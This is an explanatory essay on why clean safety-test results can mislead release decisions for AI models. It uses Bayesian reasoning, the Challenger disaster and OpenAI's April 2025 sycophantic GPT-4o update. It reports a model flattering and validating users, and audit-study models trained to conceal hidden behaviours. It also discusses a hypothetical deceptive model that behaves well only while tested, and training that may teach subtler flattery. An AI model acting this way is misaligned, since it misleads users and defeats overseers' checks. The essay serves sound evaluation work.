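# Treating the absence of measured harm as evidence of safety when releasing AI models

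## What a clean test result can and cannot show

Developers commonly treat the absence of measured harm as evidence of safety when deciding whether to release an AI model. They test each new or updated model and use the results to decide whether to ship, delay, restrict or withdraw it. A clean result means that a test, scan or survey found no harm or dangerous behaviour. Clean results range from good evidence that a model is safe to nearly worthless evidence, and "nothing found" may be reported even when no one ran a test. The person making the decision often receives the same brief report in all of these cases.

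Suppose a company trains an update to its chatbot. Tests show that the update writes better code and still refuses several hundred requests for help with weapons and malware. Nobody checks whether the extra training has made it more willing to deceive users. The summary for management correctly reads "no safety issues found", but management then treats the chance of increased deception as zero. An employee who wants to delay the release by two weeks now bears the burden of proof. They must show that something is wrong without a test that could reveal it, and if neither side produces evidence, the release goes ahead. A similar problem occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released a ChatGPT update without a dedicated test for flattery and withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

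### Capability and disposition

Coding skill is a capability, something a model can do when it tries. Deceptiveness is a disposition, something a model tends to do across situations. Researchers more often write "propensity" for the latter, and Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, draw the same line between what a system can do and what it tends to do. Further training can shift a model's dispositions whether or not anyone intended it, and such a shift is a dispositional change. (Refusing dangerous requests is a disposition too, though a narrow one, and testers have ready-made lists of prompts for it.)

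Capabilities are easier to measure, partly because more is always better. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the standard model of educational testing, in which a system of ability θ solves a task of difficulty b with probability

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1, and a sets how steeply it climbs. Raise θ and the probability rises, without exception. For dispositions they multiply two such curves:

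P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

This product is high only while θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u (A scales the peak to 1). Their example is a choice between a sure $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, $15. A system that calculates this correctly can still choose wrongly, by taking the 1% chance if it is too reckless or the sure $10 if it is too timid. The tester therefore has to work out the acceptable range of θ for each task before interpreting a score.

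Romero-Alvarado and colleagues list other problems with existing tests of disposition. Many tests ask a model what it would do in a setting where the answer has no consequences. A single summary score depends on the mix of situations in the test. A bad answer may come from a lack of skill rather than a tendency. Another problem, not on their list, is that a tendency is a rate over many situations, most of which no tester has thought of, whereas a single success is enough to show a capability.

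Dispositions can still be measured, though the methods are young. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push six families of language models towards one end or the other of four dispositions, one of which was a preference for red over blue. They estimated how far each model had moved and used the estimates to predict behaviour on held-out tasks. Predictions based on both capabilities and dispositions were more accurate than predictions based on either alone. In October 2026, Romero and colleagues extended the set to 28 dispositions, of which Machiavellianism is the closest to deceptiveness, and released a kit of rubrics and test items. They checked the kit by comparing the labels that one language model had stored with the labels that another assigned, which matched exactly for 30.5% of the items. This check did not estimate the dispositions of any AI system.

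Public reporting is also skewed towards capability. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, while results on benchmarks for safety, fairness and similar concerns remain "sparse". AI News noted that most cells in the report's table of the latter benchmarks are empty, and that only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more than two of them. Developers may have run some of the missing tests, but outsiders cannot use unpublished results.

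### The McNamara fallacy and the streetlight effect

The McNamara fallacy, a term dating from 1971, means basing decisions only on what one can measure and treating the rest as unimportant or non-existent. It is named after Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive who was US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968 and tried to run the Vietnam War by its statistics. By one account, General Edward Lansdale told him that his list of measures left out the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara pencilled the item in, then erased it because Lansdale could not measure it.

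The public-opinion researcher Daniel Yankelovich described the fallacy in four steps. First, people measure whatever is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes. Second, they disregard the rest or give it an arbitrary number, which is misleading. Third, they presume that what is hard to measure is not important, which he called "blindness". Finally, they say that it does not exist, which he called "suicide".

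Many writers, including Stavrow in *The McNamara Fallacy*, trace these steps to a 1972 work called *Corporate Priorities*. But Yankelovich had already given them in a speech, "The New Odds", to the Sales Executives Club of New York on 15 October 1971, and a marketing magazine published his article on the subject a month later. Accounts also disagree about what prompted the name. Most retellings link it to Vietnam, but a reader who commented on the drawing blog Sketchplanations cites the magazine article and says Yankelovich had in mind his own work with Ford when McNamara was there.

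The chatbot company goes through all four steps without anyone deciding to. Its engineers have a figure for coding but none for deception. The summary leaves out any risk without a figure, so management does not weigh the risk of deception.

A related error is to search where looking is easiest. In 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan retold the story of a drunkard who drops his house key and hunts for it under a street lamp some way off, because the light is better there. Kaplan called this the principle of the drunkard's search and thought it spoiled a good deal of behavioural science. *Why Scientific Studies Are So Often Wrong* (Freedman, 2010) illustrates what is now called the streetlight effect with an example from cardiology. Heart-attack patients with steady heartbeats survived most often, so in the 1980s doctors adopted drugs that steadied the heartbeat. Doctors could easily observe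 a steady rhythm, but measuring survival took longer. When researchers ran the trials, they found that some of the drugs raised the death rate.

Starting with what is easy to measure is sometimes reasonable. A test can provide evidence about a harm it doesn't measure directly if its results are correlated with that harm. The company's two tests, on coding and refusing weapons requests, would provide evidence about deception if models that did better on them also deceived less. That is an empirical question, and the company in the example has not investigated it.

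### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Finding no evidence of something can be evidence that it is absent, although people often answer a summary like "no safety issues found" by saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The philosopher Matthew Brewer traces that phrase to an 1895 paper on glaciers, whose author credited it to a fellow geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later Bell argued the opposite. Some geologists thought that the sea had once covered the land he was discussing. Bell replied that a sea on that scale would have left traces in innumerable places, and since there were hardly any, he concluded that there had been no sea. His reasoning was right, given his premise that the traces would have been plentiful and would have lasted.

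In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, Sober (2009) uses probability to argue that failing to find something counts against its existence to the degree that one would have expected to find it if it existed. When discovery was unlikely anyway, the failure is such weak evidence that treating it as no evidence seems harmless, which is how the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" survives. In model testing, a clean result is evidence of safety exactly when it is more likely if the model is safe than if it is not.

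Bayes' rule turns that into a number. Let p be the prior, the probability before the test that the update has become deceptive. Let s be the test's sensitivity, the probability that it flags the problem when the problem is present, and f its false-alarm rate, the probability that it flags a problem when there is none. A deceptive update slips through with probability 1 − s, and an honest one passes with probability 1 − f. The posterior, the probability of deception after a clean result, is the share of all clean results that come from deceptive updates:

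posterior = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Take p = 5% and f = 5%, both purely for illustration, and imagine 10,000 updates, of which 500 are deceptive.

| Test for deception | Deceptive updates not flagged | Honest updates not flagged | Probability of deception if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Weak (s = 30%) | 350 | 9,025 | 3.7% |
| Strong (s = 95%) | 25 | 9,025 | 0.28% |

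The strong test cuts the risk by a factor of about 18, and the weak one cuts it by about a quarter. Without a test the risk stays the same, and it is above zero in every row. A manager who hears "we tested for deception and found none" after a weak test will probably imagine a risk closer to the one in the bottom row. Whether 3.7% is low enough to ship depends on the harms and benefits of release, which the formula leaves out.

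The formula implies that a clean result lowers the probability of deception only if s is greater than f. If the two are equal, the probability stays the same. If s is smaller, a clean result makes deception more likely. This could happen if a deceptive model recognises the test and behaves well for its duration, and so passes more reliably than an honest model that makes mistakes.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a medical trial in which s equaled f. The trial compared a drug with an injection procedure for bleeding veins, and it enrolled 100 patients although a calculation had called for 1,800. If a worthwhile difference between the treatments existed, the trial had a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result. By the usual convention, it had the same 5% chance if there was no difference at all. A result of "not significant"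 was therefore, by itself, no evidence either way. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart. The paper also cites 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, only five of which were individually significant. Pooled, the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths, but doctors had been slow to recognize the treatment's value because most of the individual trials looked negative.

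The same arithmetic can also show that a clean result is informative. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, objects to critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether. If a bad model produces a harm on one prompt in a hundred and an acceptable model on one in two hundred, 520 prompts without a failure cut the odds that the model is the bad one by a factor of nearly 14. If both rates are ten times lower, the same result cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Rarer harms therefore require more clean trials, but Kaur's more general point is that a test's value depends on the difference between its success rates against unsafe and safe models. If an attack succeeds against 90% of both, its failure gives no evidence about which kind of model was tested.

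A clean result needs to be reported with the test's sensitivity. Measuring sensitivity requires running the test on a positive control, a model known to have the fault. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but that almost none publish the detection rate, without which "a null result cannot be weighed at all".

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how often an auditing agent could identify a model's hidden behaviour. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained the models not to confess. An agent built on another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each one and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat access, it named the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised that to 58.0%, and the worst lowered it to 22.3%. These figures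 are not the sensitivities of a real pre-release audit, because the agent knew that there was something to find, which made its task easier, and the models were trained not to confess, which made it harder. Newer auditors may well do better. The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate, because every model had a planted behaviour.

The differences in detection rate between behaviours matter more than the average, and a report that says only that an audit "found nothing" leaves them out. With chat access alone, the agent detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but detected excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. With the same 5% prior and 5% false-alarm rate, the formula gives a 0.35% chance that a model with a clean audit has the first behaviour and a 3.9% chance that it has the second.

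Brewer thinks geologists who study the early Earth are justified in treating a gap in the record as a real absence, even though they rarely expect traces to survive, because doing so pushes them to examine their assumptions about what erosion would have destroyed. That is a good reason to adopt a hypothesis for further research, but it applies poorly to a release decision, because releasing the model usually ends the research that was supposed to justify the hypothesis.

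### How a risk gets scored as zero

In the chatbot example, the estimated risk of deception became zero because nobody tested for it. The estimate should have stayed at the prior, which was 5% in the figures above. Such an omission is not necessarily careless. *Limitations*, part of a textbook from the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), points out that evaluators can only test for behaviours they have thought of, and that a more capable model may develop others. A developer can still keep one prior for all unimagined behaviours together, though it can't assign a separate prior to each.

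A risk can also go unnoticed because a test was too weak to find it. Somebody did look and found nothing, but it is a mistake to treat the remaining 3.7% risk as zero. CeSIA gives an example from capability testing. GPT-4 seemed unable to play Minecraft until researchers built software around it that let it play, so the early failures reflected the researchers' methods as much as the model's ability. Repeating a weak test may also help less than expected. Five clean results from the 30% test would lower the risk to about 1.1% if they were independent, but runs that share the same scenarios tend to miss the same problems. Kaur likewise objects to counting a hundred linked probes by one expert as a hundred trials.

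Missing data is hardest to notice when someone has recorded it as "no". Suppose the company schedules 1,000 test conversations, and its automatic grader times out on 600 and finds no deception in the other 400. If the software records each time-out as "no deception", the report shows zero cases in 1,000 conversations, even though the grader examined only 400. The result is even more misleading if the model is most likely to deceive in long conversations and those are the ones that time out.

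Counts of harm after release have the same weakness. Stanford HAI's index cites two of them. The AI Incident Database, which is compiled by human editors, recorded 362 incidents in 2025. An OECD monitor, which automatically searches news in many languages, recorded 435 in January 2026 alone. The two use different methods and thresholds, so the gap between their counts doesn't measure how much either one misses. But the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and prominent cases, and a region may have no entries in it simply because nobody reports on incidents there.

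*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on auditing content moderation, proposes recording each result as "finding", "no finding" or "uninformative", and never counting an uninformative result as "no finding". This approach would also suit model testing. One of the paper's examples is a check that looks for moderation decisions reversed on appeal. The check can only catch decisions that users are allowed to appeal. If those are a small enough share of the total, it cannot raise an alarm however bad the moderation is, so the absence of an alarm is uninformative. The paper also says auditors must set the boundary between "no finding" and "uninformative" before they extract the data. A team that sets it afterwards, with a launch date in view, can choose whichever label it prefers for a test that found nothing.

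## The Challenger launch and the demand to prove danger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had recommended against launching in the cold. NASA objected, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. The participants later testified to a presidential commission led by William Rogers, and the commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* quotes them at length.

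### The teleconference

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each field joint, where two segments met. At ignition, the pressure inside the rocket opened the joint slightly, and the rings had to fill the widening gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiffer and responds more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared sealing the gap with a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. He mainly worried that cold might delay the first ring until the second could no longer help. If the first ring failed, the second would probably seal during the first 170 milliseconds, but after 330 milliseconds it had only a slight chance.

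In January 1985, a shuttle flew after an exceptional cold spell with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any flight to that point. Hot gas blew past the first ring in two field joints and left jet-black soot. The forecast for Challenger's launch was 26°F (−3°C). In a teleconference that began at about 8:45 p.m. on 27 January 1986, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching with O-rings colder than 53°F.

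Managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, attacked the reasoning. Someone pointed out that gas had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled at the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, objected to setting a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones. He said a 53°F limit might force NASA to wait until April. Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when asked. He said he had been trying since October to get more data on how the rings behaved.

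Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then called for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching and called the data on temperature inconclusive, though two hours earlier it had given the same lack of data as its reason to wait.

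Normally a contractor had to satisfy NASA that its hardware was ready to fly. Lund told the commission that the roles were reversed that evening: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that no such proof was possible. Only one of the joints failed the next day and five held, so a "proof" that all six would fail would have been wrong. The engineers could show at most that the risk had gone up.

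Some participants denied that the burden of proof had moved. Brian Russell of Thiokol thought the discussion was much like an ordinary readiness review, and Mulloy denied telling the company to reconsider. Formally they had a point, because Thiokol could still have stopped the launch by repeating its advice. But its managers had come to think they needed much stronger evidence to do so. Legal rules can set the burden of proof in advance, but here it shifted without anyone proposing to change a rule, and Lund realised this only several days later.

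The officials who made the final decision never heard the argument. Mulloy thought it should be settled at his own level because the launch broke no existing criterion. Marshall's director, who was not in the launch decision chain, heard of Thiokol's concern at about 7 p.m., before the teleconference, and learned at about 5 a.m. that it had been resolved in favour of launching. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had known of the 53°F limit.

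### The flights without damage

The engineers' opponents argued that temperature made no difference, because O-rings had been damaged on warm days as well as cold ones. According to the Rogers Commission, the managers had compared only the flights with damage. Seven flights had O-ring damage in the field joints, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Those temperatures show no obvious pattern until the undamaged flights are added, all of which took place at 66°F or above.

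| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Field-joint damage | No damage | Boosters lost at sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 66–81°F | 20 | 3 | 16 | 1 |

The Rogers Commission took these joint temperatures from a thermal model; NASA did not measure them. From the damaged flights alone, an analyst can learn only how warm it tends to be when damage occurs. The managers needed to know how often damage occurs when it is cold, which required counting the undamaged flights too. If temperature had been irrelevant, the chance that the four coldest of the 23 inspected flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 250. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because it uses a grouping chosen after seeing the data.

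The leak check before each flight was a rival explanation for the damage. Technicians pumped air between a joint's two rings to see whether it leaked. At low pressure, the putty in front of the rings could hold the air back, so a joint could pass even if its first ring did not seal. In the terms of the previous section, the check had poor sensitivity. NASA therefore tested the field joints at 200 pounds per square inch from February 1984, up from 50 or 100. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and hot gas reached the rings through them. All four cold flights came after this change, but so did 11 warmer flights, and only two of those had field-joint damage. The leak check therefore cannot account for the effect of temperature.

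Mulloy also had favorable results from cold tests. A full-size motor had fired on the ground at 40°F without damage, and an O-ring had sealed in two laboratory tests at 30°F. But the laboratory tests did not use a real joint. Before the ground firings, workers had also smoothed out the putty, which may have removed the holes that let gas through in flight. These results were weak evidence about a launch at 31°F.

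### Estimating the risk at 31°F

All seven damaged flights landed safely, so the table gives the risk of damage and leaves open the risk of disaster. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated the latter in 1989, using only the 23 earlier flights with recovered boosters. They used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to a set of yes-or-no outcomes:

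P(damage at temperature t) = σ(α + βt).

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the previous section, and a negative β means that damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls. They fitted one version to the number of damaged rings per flight and another to whether a flight had any damage, and found strong evidence of a temperature effect. They then estimated how often damage would lead to the catastrophic failure of a joint. At 31°F, the calculated joint temperature when Challenger launched, a flight had an estimated probability of at least 13% of such a failure. Waiting for 60°F would have lowered the estimate to about 2%.

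The 13% depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Earlier flights spanned 28 degrees, and Challenger launched 22 degrees below the coldest of them. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, call this an "enormous extrapolation" and consider logistic regression inherently unsuited to it. They propose asking experts for a prior probability of damage, then calculating a separate posterior for each assumed strength of the temperature effect. Analysts in 1989 also knew, in hindsight, which part had failed and which variable to examine.

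There was less doubt about whether cold impaired the O-rings than about how much it did. In bench tests in 1985, Thiokol squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then moved the plates apart at roughly the speed at which a joint opens. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Nobody could use these results to calculate a reliable probability of failure at 31°F, and Lund had not claimed to. He had said that Thiokol did not know how far below 53°F it could safely go, which is a good reason to wait for warmer weather when waiting does little harm.

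### Survived damage as a safety margin

NASA's confidence rested largely on the flights that had come back. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman's appendix to the commission's report, describes how officials handled the O-ring erosion found after the cold flight of January 1985. Gas had eroded a ring a third of the way through its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials spoke of "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that a safety factor is spare strength in something that works as designed. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Nobody had designed the O-rings to erode, so the erosion was a sign that the engineers did not understand the joint.

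In 1984 engineers calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches and noted that a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in a test, which left a margin of only 0.005 inches. A year later a ring in the nozzle joint, a joint with a different design, lost 0.171 inches. The calculation had assumed that the ring would seal, but this one never did. Mulloy imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six launches in a row and again for Challenger.

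The shuttle's 24 safe landings were weak evidence that it was safe. Feynman found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance that 24 flights in a row would succeed, so the successes favoured the managers' figure by a factor of only about 1.3. Near-failures were stronger evidence, because a machine that fails once in 100,000 flights should rarely come close to failing in its first 24. Each damaged O-ring should have made the managers less confident, but they treated it as evidence of safety because the shuttle had landed.

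### Three explanations

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains the decision by what she calls the normalization of deviance. Each time engineers and managers found unexpected damage, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and the damage they had accepted became the standard for the next flight. Her explanation does not depend on anyone behaving recklessly, because people could follow the procedures conscientiously at every step and still end up with a dangerous rocket.

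Much of the commission's evidence fits Vaughan's account. Reviewers repeatedly accepted erosion because it was within the range of earlier flights, a range that widened with each acceptance. An 18-page briefing in February 1985 warned that cold made leaks more likely, but the one-page version that reached the top-level review left out temperature. It called the risk acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy", although NASA had officially ruled in 1982 that it could not count on the joint's second ring. But managers at Marshall also broke NASA's rules by not reporting launch constraints to a higher level, and the commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan's account explains better why damaged rings had come to seem normal by 1986 than why Thiokol reversed its position in half an hour.

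Edward Tufte, a specialist in displaying data, blamed the engineers' charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he argued that the engineers had the right theory but failed to show the evidence for it. None of the 13 charts they sent to NASA plotted damage against temperature for all flights. Tufte drew that plot himself and claimed that nobody who saw it would have dared to launch.

Boisjoly replied to Tufte in a paper written with Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002). They say that on the night of the teleconference the engineers had O-ring temperatures for only two earlier flights, those at 53°F and 75°F. In September 1985 Boisjoly had asked for the air temperature at every launch, among other data, but had received nothing. Even with those figures, someone would have had to work out how long each shuttle had stood on the pad and in what weather. Robison and colleagues also object that Tufte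 combined several kinds of damage into one score. The engineers' main fear was that a cold ring would not seal, and the two flights differed greatly in that respect. The soot at 53°F was black and extensive, while at 75°F it was light grey and covered a much smaller arc.

Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, and the paper concedes that the presentation could have been better, but it does answer the charge that the engineers had the decisive evidence but did not present it. Tufte is right about what a complete plot would have shown, and the commission also faulted both NASA and Thiokol for never analysing the full flight history. But the managers who maintained that temperature made no difference had no complete plot either, and nobody asked them for one.

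### What carries over to software

A team releasing an AI model can make the same counting error. Suppose it collects every conversation in which its chatbot deceived a user and finds that some were long and some were short. It cannot conclude that length is irrelevant until it also knows how many long and short conversations went well. The demand for proof also applies to AI releases. The employee at the chatbot company who wanted a two-week delay had to prove danger, as Boisjoly did.

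An AI developer can run thousands of test conversations before release, while NASA had 24 flights to learn from. But the Thiokol engineers could say in degrees how far outside their experience the launch would be. There is no agreed scale for how much an updated model differs from the models that people have already tested.

The largest difference between launching a shuttle and releasing a model is that a launch cannot be undone. OpenAI withdrew its flattering ChatGPT update within days, and the ability to do so limits the harm from a wrong decision to release. But a developer has to notice a problem before withdrawing a model, so this ability offers less protection against a model that deceives people successfully. A developer also cannot recall a model whose weights, the numbers that define it, are already public.

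During a delay, Challenger's joints would have become safer just by warming up on the pad. A model does not change while its release is delayed, so two more weeks reduce the risk only if someone uses them to fix a fault or run a test that could find one.

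## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the chatbot more sycophantic, meaning that it was more likely to put users' approval above everything else. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* counts "overly flattering or agreeable" responses as a typical sign of sycophancy. ChatGPT even saw potential in a café selling soggy cereal, a business plan that a user had proposed as a joke.

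A week later, OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company admitted that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) of the New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some anonymously. Their article, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, differs from the company's account on how clearly the testers had warned of the problem.

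### A reward for pleasing users

To update GPT-4o, OpenAI's engineers try many small changes to its training separately, then combine them in one model. Part of the training is reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write responses like those that scored well. The score combines several reward signals, for example for correctness, safety and whether users like the response, and the weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

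The April update combined several changes, including changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

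Two changes can each pass testing alone but fail when combined. In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest response 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.8.

| Training setup | Honest response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 30% of the weight moved to thumbs | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| A second change that adds 0.1 to flattering responses | 0.70 | 0.60 |
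| Both changes | 0.64 | 0.69 |

With either change alone, training still favours honesty. With both, it favours flattery.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the OpenAI staff who investigated concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly blamed a focus on short-term feedback. Users rate a response before they know how its advice will turn out. Someone told that a bad business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up at once and regret it only after losing money on the plan. OpenAI's diagnosis is therefore plausible, but it is unconfirmed because the company gave no results from retraining the model with one change left out.

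### What the checks could detect

OpenAI describes four main kinds of check before a release. For frontier models, it also tests for severe risks such as help with bioweapons and has people attack the model to find weaknesses.

| Check | What it covered | Ability to detect sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Low, because none tracked sycophancy |
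| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff's impressions from talking to the model | Moderate, but with no score to report |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harms by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Low, because most flattered users ask for nothing dangerous |
| Small A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of real users | Misleading, because users may like flattery |

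OpenAI also tested for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception, but mainly to track progress, and a bad result did not directly block a launch. It had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

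The A/B test did more damage than no test would have. In an A/B test, some users get the new model and others the old one, and the developer compares the two groups. OpenAI compared ratings and usage, though it had just trained the model partly on ratings of the same kind, and took the good result as a reason to launch. Suppose that 80% of sycophantic updates and 50% of sound ones would win such a comparison. If an update had a 5% chance of being sycophantic before the test, a win would raise that chance to 7.8%, because sycophantic updates win more often than sound ones.

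### The testers' warning

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update and picked a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. The version that did best in A/B tests was known internally as HH. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off.

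OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The employees who spoke to the New York Times remember a more specific warning. A member of Model Behavior said the team had found HH off, and the reporters write that the team's complaint was that it was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

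The two accounts overlap, because excessive praise can also be described as a problem of tone. OpenAI had an interest in describing the warning as vague, while the employees spoke after the fault was widely known. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the fault before launch and lacked only a measurement of it.

OpenAI describes its choice as whether to withhold the update despite good results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update and a week later called that decision "the wrong call". The testers were in much the same position as Boisjoly, who could not quantify his concern about cold O-rings. They had less evidence than he did, since he could point to soot from an earlier flight, but they could have gathered further evidence much faster. Staff could have written a few hundred bad business plans and false claims, asked both HH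 and the current model to judge them, and compared the answers. That would probably have taken days. In its account, OpenAI mentions no deadline that ruled this out, and it considers only launching or withholding the update, not delaying it briefly for a test.

The programmer Simon Willison praised the company's explanation, comparing it to a good report on a service outage. Willison (2025) judged that the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over testers' vibe checks. But these results were compatible with the testers' warning, because a model can be good at maths and popular with users while also being sycophantic. Good results on maths and popularity were therefore no reason to dismiss a warning about sycophancy.

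### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The company had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not proactively announce it, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was praising them absurdly.

Staff monitored feedback and usage for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

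The version OpenAI restored, which dated from late March and was known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because an earlier version would have been worse at maths, science and coding. The company could measure those losses, but it had no release test for sycophancy.

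Warnings had reached OpenAI by March, when Altman and other executives received many puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not yet for psychological distress.

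### The promise to block launches

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence came from proxy measurements or qualitative signals and A/B tests looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process, would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and would publish the known limitations of smaller updates. Under the first promise, a tester with a well-founded concern would no longer need a measurement to stop a release. But OpenAI did not say how strong a concern had to be, or who would decide.

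The sycophancy tests came first. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default that August, gives scores on prompts chosen because they might provoke sycophancy. The score, where lower is better, fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. When OpenAI later made GPT-5 warmer, its announcement, quoted in the developer forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, said that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". OpenAI had no such test in April, so it could not have made that statement then.

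OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. A model trained this way may stop flattering people, or it may learn to flatter them in ways the scoring misses. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises this concern in *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025), although he considers the removal of blatant flattery a large improvement. The fall in sycophancy in conversations with real users suggests that blatant flattery declined, but it is weaker evidence about subtler forms if the same kind of scoring produced the figures.

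Two months later, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the version of 15 August behaved as intended in 27% of them, and an updated version in 92%. On conversations involving emotional reliance, the figure rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI had chosen cases that models handle badly, so typical conversations went much better. Even so, these weaknesses were hard to infer from the good sycophancy scores in August. The company then added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future releases.

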